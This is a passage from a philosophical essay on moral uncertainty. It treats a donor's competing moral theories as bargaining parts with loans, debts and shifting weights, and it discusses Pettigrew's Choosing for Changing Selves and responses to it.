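The funder would probably approve of such a loan afterwards, judging by her new credences. Pettigrew discusses a parallel problem with nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. One test of a nudge is whether the person nudged approves of it. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein objected in 2019 that someone may approve afterwards only because the nudge changed their values. For the same reason, the funder's later approval is poor evidence that the loan was fair to health. Instead, she should ask whether both sides would have accepted the loan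 if they had known beforehand how it might affect her credences.

### Paying to learn which theory is true

Suppose the donor has 50% credence in each of two theories and a budget of 100, and an oracle will tell her which theory is true for a fee of 10. Each part of her values only its own cause. Without the oracle, each part gets 50; with it, the part whose theory is true gets 90 and the other gets nothing. If the parts use the donor's credences, each expects only 0.5 × 90 = 45 from consulting the oracle, so both refuse. Under the bargain, the donor should therefore not pay 10% of her budget to find out what she ought to do with the rest.

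That advice is surely wrong. If she maximised expected choiceworthiness, and a unit spent on the right cause were worth the same on either theory, she would expect a value of 50 without the oracle and 90 with it.

Plant raises this problem with the case of a philanthropist who has 40% credence in a theory that favours AI safety and 60% in one that favours helping the poor. She suspects that studying moral philosophy would leave her at 50% each. The part of her that favours AI safety stands only to gain from her studies, since its share would rise from 40% to 50%, and the other part stands only to lose. (Plant has these the wrong way round.) Plant isn't sure whether one part would overpower the other, or whether the part that favours studying would do so in its own share of her time. He also wonders how someone can learn anything about morality if all her parts are already certain, and suggests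 adding some undecided parts that could form a view.

A reply to Plant's post argues that the philanthropist's forecast is odd, because if she expects her studies to move her to 50%, she should already have moved some of the way. It also argues that since each part is supposed to be certain of its own theory, it should be certain that the oracle will endorse that theory, rather than use the donor's credences to predict the answer. The part then expects 90 instead of 50, and would accept any fee below 50. In this example, 50 is also the highest fee worth paying under expected choiceworthiness.

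The oracle's answer only needs to change how much each part owns, so a part that is certain of its beliefs doesn't have to revise them.

Parts that are certain of their own theories would also choose different weights. Their forecasts differ, so by Critch and Russell's rule the donor multiplies each part's weight by the probability that part gave to what happened. Suppose the donor thinks she would find a certain argument convincing with 60% probability if the future theory is true, and with 20% probability if the health theory is true. If she does, the future part's weight becomes 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and the health part's becomes 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the future part has two thirds of the total. By Bayes' theorem, her credence in the future theory also rises to two thirds. So if each part is certain of its own theory and the starting weights equal her credences, the policy the parts agree on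 in advance keeps the weights equal to her credences as they change.

This also affects debts to rejected theories. In the loan with a 20% chance of rejection, the future part is certain that its theory is true, so it doesn't expect the donor ever to become certain that the theory is false. It would agree at no extra charge to cancel the debt if its theory is rejected, and would still expect a profit of $1,000. The health part, assuming its own theory is true, puts the chance of cancellation at one third, so it expects to repay about $3,333. Both parts would welcome this clause, which was expensive when the parts used the donor's credences.

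This seems a good reason to make the parts certain, and it needn't disturb the donor's earlier deals. A measles outbreak isn't evidence about which theory is true, so the parts can keep using her odds for it. But certainty makes the parts with unlikely theories too willing to spend on inquiry. Suppose the donor gives a part's theory 1% credence, and the part can spend its single unit on a test that has a one in ten chance of revealing the true theory and otherwise reveals nothing. The part is certain that a revealing test would confirm its own theory and win it the remaining 99 units. It therefore expects a tenth of them, or 9.9, and buys the test. Every part with an unlikely theory and a share of the donor's money would do the same, even when she thought the test a waste.

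### Whether parts would obstruct inquiry

If the parts' weights are fixed, the oracle's answer changes nothing, so no part has a reason to stop the donor from asking or to give up anything to get the answer.

Parts that use the donor's credences are indifferent to a free oracle if every extra unit of money does as much good as the last. If returns diminish, they will oppose even a free one. Suppose a part has 50 units and values money by its square root. Those units are worth about 7.1 to it, while an even chance of 100 or nothing is worth 5, the same as 25 units for certain. Each part would therefore give up nearly half its money to keep the oracle silent.

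Parts that are certain would welcome an accurate oracle, but they would resist a charismatic teacher who converts most students regardless of what is true. They would also seek out experiences likely to strengthen their position. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Aneri, who must choose between training for the police and working as a conservation officer. She now values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and she expects police work to make her value conformity more. If her weights will follow her values, a part of her that favours conformity has reason to choose the police both because it likes the work and because it would have more influence afterwards. Plant credits Patrick Kaczmarek with the related idea that each part would look for facts that might win the others over to its existing preferences.

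No part of a single donor can stop her from reading a book, so the only danger is that she chooses badly by following the model. She can avoid this by paying for inquiry before she divides the money, although the bargain itself gives her no reason to do so. In an organisation, however, a department head who expects a review to cut their budget could withhold data or delay the review.

### Weighing past, present and future values

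*Choosing for Changing Selves* is a book-length account of how to choose when your values have changed or may change. Pettigrew treats a person as a group whose members are her selves at different times. Each self k gives an outcome o a utility uₖ(o), and the person chooses by the weighted average

U(o) = w₁u₁(o) + w₂u₂(o) + …

with weights that add up to one. She combines U with the credences she has now to find the option with the highest expected value. Her selves' utilities have to be on a common scale, just as theories do under expected choiceworthiness.

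Fernando, a character based partly on Parfit's Russian, can sign an irreversible agreement to give 10% of his pension to effective charities. He wants to sign now, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Suppose his present self scores signing at 10 and not signing at 0, and his retired self reverses those scores. If his present self has 60% of the weight, signing gets a weighted score of 6 and not signing gets 4, so he signs.

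Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to give more weight to selves whose memories and values are closer to your present ones. But the retired Fernando can do the same. With 60% of the weight on his values in retirement, he would cancel by 6 to 4 if the agreement allowed it. So this way of setting the weights doesn't by itself keep a plan in place when values change. Fernando needs the irreversible agreement for the same reason the Russian needed his document.

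Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the account gives Fernando little guidance, because rationality requires only that the weights sum to one. She also imagines Fernanda, who would like to spend the money on quirky portraits but knows that when she retires she will prefer to give it to charity. If closeness to her present self sets the weights, she should choose the portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to give Fernanda's later values more weight because they are morally better. Pettigrew's account allows this but doesn't require it. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a short summary of the book's approach, Pettigrew accepts that our duties to our other selves leave "a lot of wiggle room". Burri doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

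Another way to choose between sets of values is to ask which set you would prefer to have. Strohmaier (2021), reviewing Pettigrew's book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, suggests that such higher-order preferences deserve more than the three pages Pettigrew gives them. In a later paper on autonomy, Pettigrew argues that these preferences often change along with a person's other values. For example, the young Russian would prefer to keep his ideals, but once he is older he may be glad to have lost them.

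The part of the book closest to internal debts concerns past values. In Pettigrew's example, Blandine spent years hoping to be a musician, and studied hard at school instead of seeing her friends. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and came to care most about physics. Her studies have earned her a university place, but friends have also asked her to join a band. Pettigrew argues that a self that has justly benefited from the sacrifices of past selves owes their preferences some weight, so Blandine should still take her old love of music into account.

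But he excludes anything done in the expectation of a return, which he calls an investment. Otherwise people could do you unwanted favours to put you in their debt. An internal loan at interest is an investment, so this principle doesn't support repaying it. A part that gave up $4,000 without expecting a return would have a better claim to consideration than one that lent it. Even Blandine's studies may have been an investment. Pettigrew says that she studied partly because she didn't expect to earn much from music, so the point of her studies may have been to support her as a musician.

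A duty to give past values some weight may also change very little. If the donor gives her abandoned values 20% of the weight and her present ones 80%, and each dollar does as much good as the last, maximizing the weighted average will usually mean giving all her money to the cause she now favours. Her past values make a difference mainly when she is nearly undecided. A debt of $5,000, by contrast, stays the same size however she feels about the cause.

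Pettigrew also assumes that a person's values aren't beliefs about what is objectively valuable. If they were, he says, Blandine would have no reason to consult her old values, because her present beliefs would already include whatever wisdom the old ones held. The donor's moral credences are beliefs of this kind. If she has changed them for good reasons, she has already taken her earlier credences into account, and giving them further weight would count the same evidence twice.
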